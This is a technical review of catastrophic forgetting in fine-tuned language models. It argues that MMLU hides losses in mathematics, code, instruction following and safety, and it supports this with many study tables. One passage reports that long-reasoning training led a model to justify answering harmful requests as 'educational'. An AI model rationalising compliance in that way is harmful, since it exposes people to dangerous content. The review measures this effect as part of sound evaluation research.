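Developers of specialised models often report that MMLU hardly changed and conclude that general ability survived. The conclusion follows if three premises hold:

1. MMLU tests a fair sample of what people mean by general ability.
2. The abilities it leaves out rise and fall with the ones it tests.
3. Damage to a tested ability lowers the score.

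The argument may still hold if one of its premises is weak. For example, MMLU has no questions that require a long written solution, but it could still detect a loss of mathematical skill if every such loss also lowered the MMLU score.

### What MMLU samples

MMLU covers 57 subjects, but every question is multiple choice with four options, so it tests only a narrow range of the ways a model can use knowledge. *CapTrack* uses 28 benchmarks to test a wider range of abilities, many of which MMLU does not test, including answering in other languages, calling tools, citing sources and keeping to earlier instructions in a conversation. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher than before on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher on IFEval, but 16.4% lower on tests in several languages.

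MMLU-type tests also miss most of what post-training adds. In the comparison by Padmanabhan and colleagues, post-training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 23.5 points on IFEval, 22.6 on HumanEval and 22.4 on MATH-Hard, a set of the harder MATH problems, but by only 0.8 on MMLU-Pro. If fine-tuning wiped out everything post-training added, the model's MMLU-Pro score would fall by less than a point. The first premise therefore holds for knowledge, but not for much of what makes a model useful.

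### A steady score beside large losses

Padmanabhan and colleagues then measured what models lose in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four post-trained models on 5,000 synthetic news passages that contradict what the models had learned, for example by reporting changes in the lives of well-known people. They updated all the weights with ordinary next-token training for one pass, using the learning rate at which each model learned the most news. The table gives the score changes in percentage points.

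| Model | News questions | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | MATH-Hard | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +18.2 | 0.0 | −8.3 | −13.4 | −15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +25.4 | −4.6 | −14.9 | −25.4 | −9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +15.0 | −3.1 | −17.1 | −6.2 | −8.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +19.1 | −7.8 | −10.0 | −7.8 | −9.8 |

Qwen2.5-7B lost half its mathematics score and about a tenth of its MMLU-Pro score. The MMLU-Pro drop, 4.6 points, is about seven times the unpaired standard error, so a careful developer would have noticed that something was wrong, but not how much. Qwen2.5-3B lost more than a third of its mathematics score while its MMLU-Pro score rose by 0.04 points, so the developer would have seen no warning there.

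The same models also trained on 3,226 biomedical documents, which makes eight runs in all. In three of the eight, MMLU-Pro moved by less than a point, while MATH-Hard fell by at least 3.9 points and HumanEval by at least 6.1. A fall of 6 points on HumanEval's 164 problems could be chance in a single run, but the mathematics and code scores both fell in all three runs.

Padmanabhan and colleagues noticed that the models lost most on the tests where post-training had helped most. For each model, they correlated the gain from post-training with the loss from news training across seven tests. The correlation was 0.83 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.94 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. Both the gain and the loss are calculated from the same post-trained score, so errors in that score push the correlation up. But the gains of 20 points or more are too large for such errors to explain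 most of the pattern.

They conclude that fine-tuning moves a model back towards its pretrained version. This would explain why MMLU-type scores are steadier, since pretraining supplies most of the knowledge they measure. Qwen3-8B fits this explanation less well. Its pretrained version scored 47.4% on MMLU-Pro and its post-trained version 34.7%, so a move back should have raised the score, but news training lowered it to 26.9%.

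### Distillation from split documents

Padmanabhan and colleagues designed their own method, Distillation via Split Contexts (DiSC), to teach the same documents with less damage. This is the self-distillation described earlier, in which the teacher sees a document's earlier sentences and the student does not. The method picks five sentences from each document, always including the last. With $s_i$ as the $i$th sentence and $I$ as the set of chosen positions, training minimises

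$$L_{\text{DiSC}} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\,\|\,p_S(s_i)\big)$$

Suppose an invented article opens with a footballer's move to Lisbon, and a later sentence begins "The player's new home in". The teacher gives "Lisbon" a high probability, and the student has to learn about the move to do the same. For words that the earlier sentences do little to predict, the two copies already give similar probabilities, so training changes little. Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, raises the probability of every word in the article, including those that only reflect its phrasing.

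The method takes little compute for distillation, because neither copy has to generate text. The teacher processes the document once, and the student processes all the chosen sentences in one pass, with a mask that stops each sentence from attending to the others.

To compare methods fairly, the researchers chose the learning rate for each method that taught the model the most while lowering its scores on IFEval, MATH-Hard and HumanEval by no more than about 5 points each. Models then learned more with DiSC than with ordinary fine-tuning in all eight combinations of model and documents, though some of the leads on the 209 biomedical questions were only a few answers. The results for Qwen2.5-7B on the news documents were as follows.

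| Training | News questions | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 42.9% | 80.7% | 49.9% |
| Fine-tuning, rate chosen for news alone | 40.9% | 38.3% | 65.8% | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning, losses limited | 36.3% | 42.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% |
| DiSC, losses limited | 44.2% | 41.3% | 77.7% | 44.3% |

Changing the learning rate removed most of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning, as the settings view predicts, but it lowered the score on the news by 4.6 points, a loss that DiSC avoided.

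Developers would not have to choose which tests to run if a measurement on the training data reliably predicted forgetting. The KL law from *RL's Razor* suggested that the KL divergence between the original and trained models could do this, so Padmanabhan and colleagues measured it on the training documents and checked whether it predicted the losses. For news, its correlation with forgetting on IFEval and MATH-Hard was between 0.22 and 0.54 in two models. For biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were between −0.40 and −0.55, and the fourth was 0.39. Each correlation is based on only six training runs, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level. The results neither confirm nor refute the law, but they are too weak for developers to rely on KL divergence instead of tests.

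### Written answers and fixed options

Joshi and colleagues found a similar divide when they grouped their tests of old abilities by answer format. In one group the model chooses among fixed options, and in the other it writes a reply that a program or a second model marks. At their highest learning rate, scores in the written group fell by an average of 20 to 49 points, depending on the task and method, while scores in the fixed-option group fell by 3 to 8.

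The divide remained at the settings the researchers chose for both gain and retention. These are Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores before and after training on bar exam questions.

| Test | Form of answer | Before | After SFT | After SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Fixed options | 71.8% | 71.6% | 71.7% |
| HellaSwag | Fixed options | 62.0% | 60.9% | 61.0% |
| WinoGrande | Fixed options | 71.0% | 71.2% | 72.6% |
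| TruthfulQA | Fixed options | 47.9% | 39.3% | 45.4% |
| MATH | Written | 72.3% | 52.9% | 70.0% |
| Code (HumanEval and MBPP) | Written | 60.1% | 45.4% | 55.1% |
| IFEval | Written | 73.3% | 50.4% | 50.0% |
| WildGuardTest (harmful requests) | Written | 77.2% | 65.2% | 70.9% |
| WildJailbreak (disguised harmful requests) | Written | 21.5% | 10.7% | 11.8% |

MMLU scores alone don't distinguish the three versions of the model. After SFT, the model gave about 28 fewer correct answers out of 13,539 on MMLU, but its mathematics score fell by 19 points. The SDFT model scores 17 points higher in mathematics than the SFT model. In a 14-billion-parameter model, SFT on the same questions lowered the MMLU score by 0.2 points and the MATH score by 19.6.

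Professional law makes up 11% of MMLU, so when the models were trained on multiple-choice law questions, gains in law could have hidden small losses in other subjects. That overlap can't explain why MMLU fell much less than IFEval (1.3 points against 33) in the tool-use run with the harsher settings.

### The case for correlated losses

The best evidence for the second premise comes from the same experiments. Joshi and colleagues correlated the score changes on each pair of tests across all their runs on the science task, which covered different learning rates, batch sizes and both methods. Most pairs were strongly correlated, so settings that damaged one ability tended to damage the others.

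This is how they could use three tests instead of nine to choose their settings. They tried all 84 possible groups of three, and 23 led to the same choice as the full set on the science task, for both SFT and SDFT. From those 23 they picked MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest, one of 12 groups that also matched the full set on tool use and the bar exam. The other 11 came close, and even the worst result was less than 1.4 points below the best available total of gain and retention.

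However, a correlation describes whether two scores move together, not how far each one moves. If every change in MMLU were a twentieth of the change in MATH, the correlation would be 1, but a 2-point fall on MMLU would accompany a 40-point fall on MATH. The actual ratio varies, but the falls at the highest learning rate suggest that a drop of a few points on MMLU should worry a developer far more than its size implies.

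The successful group of three tests also included MATH and WildGuardTest, whose scores changed much more than MMLU's. Joshi and colleagues do not report how well MMLU would have worked alone. They used only 503 of its questions to choose settings, and a single score on those questions has a standard error of 2 points. Picking the best of several runs is also easier than showing that the chosen run did no harm. On the bar exam, the three tests correctly picked the best available SFT run, but that run had still lost 9.9 points on the old tests.

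*CapTrack* found far weaker links between abilities. The correlation between changes was below 0.3 in size for 67% of pairs and high for only 5%, with a median of 0.21. The two studies varied different things. Joshi and colleagues changed the settings for one model on one task, and a learning rate that is far too high damages almost everything at once. *CapTrack* compared seven models, two subject areas and several training methods, mostly at low learning rates, and it measured habits such as answer length and formatting as well as accuracy.

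So the second premise is closest to true when the learning rate is destructive, and weaker at the gentle settings that a careful developer would choose. For example, the science model that Joshi and colleagues selected lost 9 points on IFEval, while its MMLU score changed by only 0.3.

### Damage that the score misses

Removing part of a model is a severe test of the third premise because it is certain to damage the model. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) deleted about a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained what was left. One version of Gemma2-2B kept 92.5% of its MMLU score, or about 87% of its lead over guessing, but only 4% of its GSM8K score. Llama-3.1-8B did better after retraining on answers written by the complete model, keeping 98.4% of its score on MMLU, 75.8% on GSM8K and 63.4% on a stricter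 version of HumanEval.

This is partly because errors accumulate in a long answer. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it solves 82% of problems (0.99²⁰). At 95% per step, it solves 36%. The same decline in per-step accuracy lowers scores by 4 points on one-step questions and 46 points on 20-step problems.

Accumulation is only part of the explanation, because the model also lost some of its ability to do arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only whether the correct next token was the most probable. Accuracy fell from 96% to 37% when they removed the layers, and retraining brought it back to 74%. Pruning damages a model more crudely than fine-tuning does, so these figures don't predict what fine-tuning will do. But they do show that a model can lose a basic skill and keep nearly all of its MMLU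 score.

Even for facts, choosing an answer is easier than producing one. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train three models on multiple-choice medical questions with explanations. They then tested the models on MMLU's non-medical subjects and on TriviaQA, where a model has to produce the answer itself.

| Model | MMLU, non-medical: before | After | TriviaQA: before | After |
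|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.8% | 65.5% | 65.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.3% | 73.8% | 33.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 66.7% | 67.5% | 30.6% | 1.0% |

TriviaQA and MMLU cover different facts, so the researchers also turned some TriviaQA questions into multiple-choice ones. On these questions, accuracy fell from 63.1% to 43.8% when the model wrote its own answers, but barely changed when it chose from a list.

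Performance on the specialised task can also fall while the MMLU score barely changes. *Third Eye* (2026) studied models that improve themselves over repeated rounds of training. After a further round, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on the tasks it was training for fell by 6.45 points, while its retention score, which uses MMLU questions, changed by 0.01.

### Falls that don't mean lost knowledge

Tests that require written answers have the opposite weakness, because a model's score can fall even when it still has the knowledge. Chen, Wang and colleagues read 300 of the TriviaQA answers that had been right before medical training and wrong after it. They found that 77.3% were marked wrong because of their format or length, since the marking program compares each reply word for word with the expected answer. Adding four worked examples to the prompt corrected 90% of the 300. MMLU was the better measure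 of what the models knew, while TriviaQA better reflected the answers a user would have received.

MMLU scores can also fall when general ability has survived. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro dropped from 34.7% to 11.3%, close to guessing, when they switched on its "thinking" mode, which makes it reason before answering but leaves its weights unchanged. After retraining on public chat answers, one of the pruned Llama models scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than chance, but still solved 25.2% of GSM8K problems. When Shrestha and colleagues instead retrained the same pruned model on the unpruned model's answers to the same prompts, it scored 65.7% on MMLU.

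Fine-tuning can cause such format failures by accident. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed. The original model scored 77.2% on their Greek test, and the three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The low-scoring run left out the requested answer line in 41% of its replies, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. Its logic score also fell sharply because it answered "unknown" to many statements it should have called true. A developer who had trained only that run might have reported that the training method causes serious forgetting, although it usually causes little.

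A single score after training therefore can't show whether knowledge is gone or hidden, as *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) also argues. But written and multiple-choice tests err in opposite directions, so they are useful together. If a model can no longer write an answer but still picks it from a list, it has probably kept the fact. Joshi and colleagues suggest making multiple-choice versions of written tests for this reason.

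### Which tests to run, and how to report them

Running only MMLU, MATH and a refusal test is reasonable when comparing settings, since these tests worked on all three of Joshi and colleagues' tasks. More tests are needed to claim that the finished model kept its general ability. The table below adds tests of the abilities that fell most while MMLU stayed steady. Its last column gives the margin of error for a before-and-after comparison, defined as half the width of the paired 95% confidence interval. This assumes that 15% of answers change between right and wrong, with equal numbers changing in each direction.

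| Test | Questions | What it adds | Margin (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | Knowledge the model can recognise | ±0.6 |
| TriviaQA | sample of 2,000 | Facts the model can supply unaided | ±1.7 |
| MATH | 5,000 | Long written reasoning | ±1.1 |
| HumanEval and MBPP | 664 | Working code | ±2.9 |
| IFEval | 541 | Obeying exact instructions | ±3.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 | Refusing harmful requests | ±1.8 |

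Developers should also test whatever else their users depend on, such as tool calls, other languages or conversations of several turns. In *CapTrack*, tool use was mostly stable, but some models became much worse at other languages and at conversations of several turns. Having a language model pick the better of two replies is a poor substitute for such tests. *The Resolution Blind Spot* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) describes a project in which such a judge scored two versions of a model 61 to 61 on 144 prompts. On 1,359 multiple-choice questions in computer science, one version was 2.9 points better, a statistically clear difference.

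Developers should decide before training how large a loss they would accept on each test, and claim retention only if the whole interval for the change lies within that limit. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which a small test that finds no significant fall is taken as evidence of retention. With a limit of 2 points, a model could pass on MMLU after a measured fall of up to about 1.4. It could not pass on IFEval even with an unchanged score, because the margin of error is wider than the limit. Passing would require about 1,440 prompts instead of 541, or a looser limit stated in advance.

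Evaluations should report each test's result separately, with the number of answers lost and gained. *CapTrack* found models whose average over all tests was nearly unchanged although whole groups of abilities had declined. Losses and gains can also cancel out within a single test. Zhang and Fan's better version scored 70.79%, against 70.86% for the original, but 50 answers had turned wrong and 49 had turned right. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) recommends dividing the number of lost answers by the number that were originally right, which here gives 50 out of 963, or 5.2%. A breakdown by subject also helps. When Harmon and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-14B before and after instruction tuning, forgetting was 8.0% overall, but 4.5% in science and technology and 23.4% on general knowledge questions.

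Developers should also report how many replies the marking program could not read or, if they score MMLU by letter probabilities, the total probability on A, B, C and D. In Zhang and Fan's weaker versions, that total fell from 100% to between 85% and 91%, an early sign that the models were departing from the answer format.

If a score falls beyond the limit, the developer should repeat the test with worked examples in the prompt and a more lenient marker, then try briefly retraining the model on unrelated answers from the original model. If the score recovers, that would show that the ability is still there, but the model as released still fails the test, so the developer should report both scores. To summarise the bar exam model honestly, the developer would report that its ability to recognise answers on MMLU was unchanged, but that it lost 19 points in mathematics, 15 in code, 23 in following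 instructions and 12 in handling harmful requests. The summary would also need to include the fact that nobody has yet tested how much of this loss a better prompt would restore.

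## What happened to general ability in released specialised models

In most of the experiments above, researchers trained a model on one narrow dataset, often to study forgetting. Companies and research groups that release specialised models tend to use more data from more sources, and their models could lose either more or less general ability than the experimental ones.

Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 post-trained models with the models they started from. They used 12 public benchmarks, including MMLU, and sorted the questions into nine groups, such as mathematics, logic and science. The trained models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an answer letter. The table shows the share of all questions each model lost (right before training, wrong after) and gained (the reverse), after the correction for lucky guesses.

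| Model | Training | Lost, all groups | Gained, all groups | Lost, liberal arts | Gained, liberal arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | reasoning, from a base model | 9.3% | 15.4% | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | reasoning, from a base model | 6.0% | 10.0% | 3.6% | 6.1% |
| s1.1-7B | reasoning, little data | 7.7% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 6.3% |
| s1.1-32B | reasoning, little data | 3.9% | 6.2% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
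| LIMO-32B | mathematics, little data | 2.6% | 6.2% | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| OpenThinker-7B | reasoning, much broad data | 12.6% | 7.7% | 15.8% | 5.5% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | reasoning, much broad data | 8.4% | 9.7% | 9.8% | 5.7% |
| OpenThinker2-32B | reasoning, much broad data | 2.9% | 5.3% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| OpenCodeReasoner-7B | code, much narrow data | 17.7% | 6.7% | 19.4% | 4.3% |
| OpenCodeReasoner-14B | code, much narrow data | 14.9% | 5.8% | 12.8% | 4.2% |
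| OpenMath2-8B | mathematics, much narrow data | 28.8% | 4.2% | 32.1% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | further pretraining on code | 7.6% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | further pretraining on mathematics | 12.9% | 6.3% | 20.0% | 1.6% |

The figures for all groups weight each group equally, so a "culture" group with only two tasks, on sport and film recommendations, counts as much as all of science. The liberal arts group is a better guide to general knowledge because it consists of 19 MMLU subjects, from law to geography.

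### Distilled reasoning models

The R1-Distill models are the best-known distilled models in the table. The Chinese company DeepSeek made them by training Qwen and Llama models on answers from its large reasoning model, R1. The two in the table gained more answers than they lost, but the comparison favours them because they could reason before they answered, which helps most in mathematics. Harmon and colleagues gave the base models worked examples to teach them the answer format, but on MMLU those examples contained no reasoning.

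It is fairer to compare the distilled models with the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same base models, because both received the same prompt. The next table gives their accuracy, corrected for guessing.

| Group | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, distilled | Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5-32B, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal arts | 67.5% | 65.8% | 80.9% | 85.2% |
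| Science and technology | 57.8% | 62.7% | 76.5% | 84.2% |
| Mathematics | 46.9% | 72.8% | 80.0% | 91.4% |
| Culture | 46.2% | 36.5% | 62.1% | 55.4% |

Distillation from R1 therefore caused little or no loss of MMLU-type knowledge in these models compared with ordinary instruction tuning. They did worse on the two culture tasks, which suggests that distillation weakened some narrower abilities.

Comparing a distilled model only with its starting model can hide a loss of general ability. The baseline for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already lost much of its general knowledge. In the liberal arts, the general Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.2%, the mathematics model 49.5% and the distilled model 56.2%. Distillation raised the score by 6.7 points, but the distilled model still scored 18 points lower than the general one.

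### Small, broad and narrow training sets

The s1.1 and LIMO models started from instruction-tuned Qwen models and learned from small sets of worked reasoning. They all gained more correct answers than they lost, and the larger s1.1 models lost fewer than the smaller ones. Some of the changes are noise, because the models sampled their answers at random. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, lost 1.3% of answers and gained 1.4%. These figures give a rough estimate of the noise, because its further training barely improved even the mathematics it targeted. LIMO-32B's loss of 2.6% is not far above that level.

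Results with large training sets varied much more. OpenThinker3-7B and OpenCodeReasoner-7B both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but OpenCodeReasoner-7B lost twice as many correct answers. Harmon and colleagues suggest that the breadth of OpenThinker's data helped. However, the first OpenThinker-7B also had broad training data, and its liberal arts score fell from 73.0% to 59.2%. Harmon and colleagues conclude that no single factor explains the results in this category.

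The Qwen coder and mathematics models were further pretrained on large collections of specialised text, which is not distillation. These models and the ones they started from are all base models, so the prompts were alike before and after. The coder models lost between 6.4% and 8.0% of answers, and the loss did not shrink steadily as model size increased from 3 to 32 billion parameters. The mathematics model lost a fifth of all liberal arts answers and gained almost none.

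### Correct answers in the wrong form

Harmon and colleagues told the models to end with a line such as "Answer: B". When they read the replies, they found that some heavily specialised models gave a number instead of a letter if the options were numbers. For the MMLU question about how many entries are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, such a model might correctly write "76" but get no credit because the scoring program counts only "B" as right. Some models, including the OpenCodeReasoner models, embedded their answers in Python code.

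Answering with numbers can't explain most of the losses, because it should lower scores most in mathematics, where options are often numbers, and little in history or law. OpenCodeReasoner-7B's score fell by 11 points in mathematics but by 20 in the liberal arts. Answers embedded in code could lower scores in any subject, so it is unclear how much knowledge this model lost.

Qwen2.5-Coder had a similar problem. In a separate test without worked examples in the prompt, coder models sometimes answered a question about an American president and then kept writing code. Their apparent forgetting was much greater in that test than in the one with examples. The losses in the table come from the test with examples, so they exclude much of this effect.

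### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Harmon and colleagues put models trained with SFT in the same categories as models trained with reinforcement learning because the two kinds behaved alike. The closest comparison is between R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Qwen's developers trained with reinforcement learning. Both started from the Qwen2.5-32B base model. QwQ lost 5.4% of answers and gained 10.3%, almost the same as the distilled model's 6.0% and 10.0%.

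Reinforcement learning did not always preserve old skills either. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, whose developers used GRPO, lost 21.4% of answers relative to the mathematics base model and gained 6.7%. It often failed to follow the instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages. The models also differ in their data and training settings, so these results don't refute the case for on-policy training. They do suggest that whether a released model was trained with SFT or reinforcement learning is a poor predictor of how much it forgot.

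### Losses concentrated in a few subjects

LIMO's data consist of 817 carefully chosen mathematics problems with solutions. The released 32-billion-parameter model lost few correct answers, but when Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained three smaller models on the same data, they found large losses in some subjects (*SAE as a Crystal Ball*, 2026). The table gives the changes on MMLU-Pro in percentage points.

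| Subject | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | −11.97 | −9.80 | −9.29 |
| Physics | −5.70 | −5.24 | −0.54 |
| Chemistry | −5.39 | −6.36 | −0.62 |
| Computer science | −0.97 | −4.88 | −3.66 |
| Law | −3.72 | −0.19 | −1.73 |
| Mathematics | −0.89 | −2.89 | +1.41 |
| History | −0.26 | +0.26 | −0.79 |

The average change over Llama3-8B's 14 subjects, weighted equally, is a loss of only 2.7 points.

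Both findings can be true because the studies differ in several ways. Zhang and colleagues' models were about a quarter of the size of the released one, and among the s1.1 models, the 7B lost twice as many answers as the 32B. MMLU-Pro is also harder than MMLU and requires more reasoning. Harmon and colleagues reported results for broad groups, and electrical engineering is one of 24 MMLU subjects in their science group, so a large loss there would barely change the group's result. Testing the released LIMO model on MMLU-Pro by subject would show how much each difference matters.

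Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict before training which subjects would change most. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They added two solved LIMO problems to the model's prompt and identified the 100 features that changed most. They then measured how strongly solved examples from each MMLU-Pro subject affected those features. The resulting score correlated at 0.77 to 0.81 with the actual size of the changes. However, they calculated this correlation on the subjects that changed most and least, which tends to make it look stronger than it is across all subjects.

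A developer could use the prediction to decide where to use replay. Zhang and colleagues added 220 engineering and law questions to LIMO, with answers that Qwen2.5-7B had written before training. Extra engineering examples improved engineering scores substantially, but extra law examples hardly changed law scores, which had fallen little. When they divided the examples according to the predictions, the model scored 80.1% on a mathematics test, compared with 81.3% after training on LIMO alone and 74.7% before training.

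### Whether training in mathematics helps elsewhere

Developers train many specialised models on mathematics because a program can check the answers, and they hope the reasoning will carry over to other subjects. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) reported that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on mathematics transferred poorly. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang et al., 2026) reproduced this finding, then showed that it depended on how long training lasted.

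Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long reasoning written by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but worse at following instructions. After eight passes, many of the scores that had fallen were above their starting values. The model's answers grew very long while the scores were down, then shortened as they recovered. A developer who stopped after one pass could mistake the drop for a permanent one.

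Ren and colleagues started from base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions reliably, so their results mainly concern gaining abilities. The experiments on training settings mostly measured how well instruction-tuned models kept abilities they already had. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict with the advice to train gently. Overly aggressive training, with a high, constant learning rate and 16 passes over the data, still lowered scores broadly, even in mathematics.

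The training data could also move MMLU-Pro and IFEval in opposite directions, as these final scores show.

| Training data | Qwen3-14B: MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-14B: IFEval | InternLM2.5-20B: MMLU-Pro | InternLM2.5-20B: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.8% | 64.2% | 34.3% | 51.1% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 74.4% | 68.9% | 61.5% | 46.9% |
| Countdown puzzles with long reasoning | 65.4% | 61.3% | 47.5% | 39.6% |
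| Mathematics with short human solutions | 59.0% | 52.8% | 38.9% | 39.1% |

Training on Countdown puzzles, which contain only simple arithmetic, raised Qwen3-14B's MMLU-Pro score by 3.6 points and lowered its IFEval score by 2.9. Both changes could be due to chance, since the researchers apparently used only 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and IFEval has 541 prompts. The evidence from InternLM is much stronger, since its MMLU-Pro score rose by 13.2 points and its IFEval score fell by 11.5. The puzzles can't have taught these models history or law, so the MMLU-Pro gains must come mainly from better use of what they already knew. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models learned general habits such as checking their work and backing out of mistakes.

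Training on long reasoning also weakened the models' refusal of harmful requests. After this training, Qwen3-14B justified answering such requests, for instance by calling them educational, in 67.3% of its replies. The figure was 31.0% after training on the same problems and solutions without the long reasoning, and 6.3% in the base model. The model's MMLU-Pro score rose by 12.6 points in the long-reasoning run.

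### Specialised models compared with their parents

The largest reported losses in released models are on tests that require written answers. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 fine-tuned models with the general models they came from. Sixteen were popular mathematics and coding models that others had released, and the researchers trained the other three to estimate the nutrients in a meal. The table shows average scores for some of the tests.

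| Specialism | Test | Parents | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 (the specialised skill) | 11.3% | 56.0% |
| Mathematics | IFEval | 71.3% | 52.7% |
| Mathematics | MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 90.6% | 50.2% |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench (the specialised skill) | 20.1% | 55.5% |
| Coding | IFEval | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| Coding | SQuAD2.0 (questions about a passage) | 86.1% | 62.5% |
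| Coding | CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 95.9% | 62.2% |
| Coding | ACPBench (planning) | 77.0% | 65.9% |
| Nutrition | Replying in the user's language | 77.3% | 1.9% |
| Nutrition | Recognising that a request is not about food | 98.8% | 22.6% |

Tang and colleagues report an average loss of 33.2 percentage points on general abilities across 11 results. The two largest losses come from nutrition models that Tang's team trained. The released models alone lost an average of 23.7 points, still far more than most of the losses that Harmon and colleagues found.

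The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. Tang and colleagues did not use MMLU, and many of their tests measure whether a model does what the user asked. In SQuAD2.0 and CoQA, the passage supplies the information, so forgotten facts can't be the main reason for a low score. A 14-billion-parameter OpenCodeReasoner model scored 73.4 points lower than its parent on CoQA, while the 14B OpenCodeReasoner model in Harmon and colleagues' study fell by 13 points over their mostly multiple-choice tests. Models that had become much better at competition mathematics are also unlikely to have forgotten how to solve the easier problems in MGSM. They may have ignored the required language or answer format instead.

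Such failures matter most when a request needs both the old and the new abilities. On MathIF, which adds formatting rules to mathematics problems, specialised models solved 65.0% of the problems, while their parents solved 40.6%. But the specialised models followed the formatting rules only 21.3% of the time, down from 50.1% for their parents. One model found the right remainder of a polynomial division but wrote a capital R, although the user had asked for lowercase letters only.

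### Merging a specialised model with its original

Developers can try to recover lost abilities without further training by merging the specialised model with the one it came from. The simplest method averages each pair of corresponding weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{specialised}}$$

Averaging the weights of two good models doesn't always produce a good model. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. With weights of 2 and 0.5, it returns the input unchanged, and so does a second model with weights of 0.5 and 2. Averaging them gives two weights of 1.25, which multiply the input by about 1.56. Merging works best when the two models' weights are close enough that the weights between them also give a good model.

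Harmon and colleagues merged three released specialised models with their originals, with very different results. Merging worked well for OpenThinker-7B with $\alpha = 0.8$. On MMLU, after correcting for guessing, the merged model scored 67.3%, compared with 66.1% for the original and 60.0% for OpenThinker. It recovered all of the liberal arts score that OpenThinker had lost and kept most of the gain in mathematics. The same method worked badly for OpenThinker3-7B. The original and specialised models both scored above 60%, but the merged models scored 25% and 32%, and often repeated words without giving an answer.

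The results for the third case, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, were also poor, but they are hard to interpret. The paper describes merging the coder model with the general Qwen2.5 base model, but in seven of the eight groups that can be compared, the scores listed for the two parents are those of the coder model and its instruction-tuned version. Either the labels or the baselines seem to be wrong.

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, had more consistent success. They trained eight instruction-tuned Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on up to 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text, then merged each one with its original. They used spherical interpolation (SLERP), which follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line. If $\Omega$ is the angle between them and $t$ is the share of the way towards the specialised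 model, then

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\text{specialised}}$$

The value of $t$ varied across layers and types of weight. The table shows results for four of the models on German versions of MMLU and GSM8K.

| Model | MMLU: original | After training | Merged | GSM8K: original | After training | Merged |
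|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57.1% | 57.5% | 58.4% | 44.5% | 40.7% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.5% | 66.7% | 67.2% | 48.0% | 62.8% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.1% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 71.2% | 57.9% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 70.8% | 71.0% | 78.8% | 72.0% | 76.2% |

Medical training did not lower the MMLU scores of these four models, even before merging. But scores on GSM8K, which requires written solutions, fell in three of them, by up to 13 points. Merging reversed the drop in two of those three models and recovered more than half of it in the third, Qwen3-8B.

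Doll and colleagues correctly report that every merged model matched or beat its original on the average of five general tests, but their table overstates one improvement. It lists an average of 41.8% for the original Qwen2.5-3B, whose five scores average 50.2%. The merged model averaged 50.9%, so the gain was only 0.7 percentage points.

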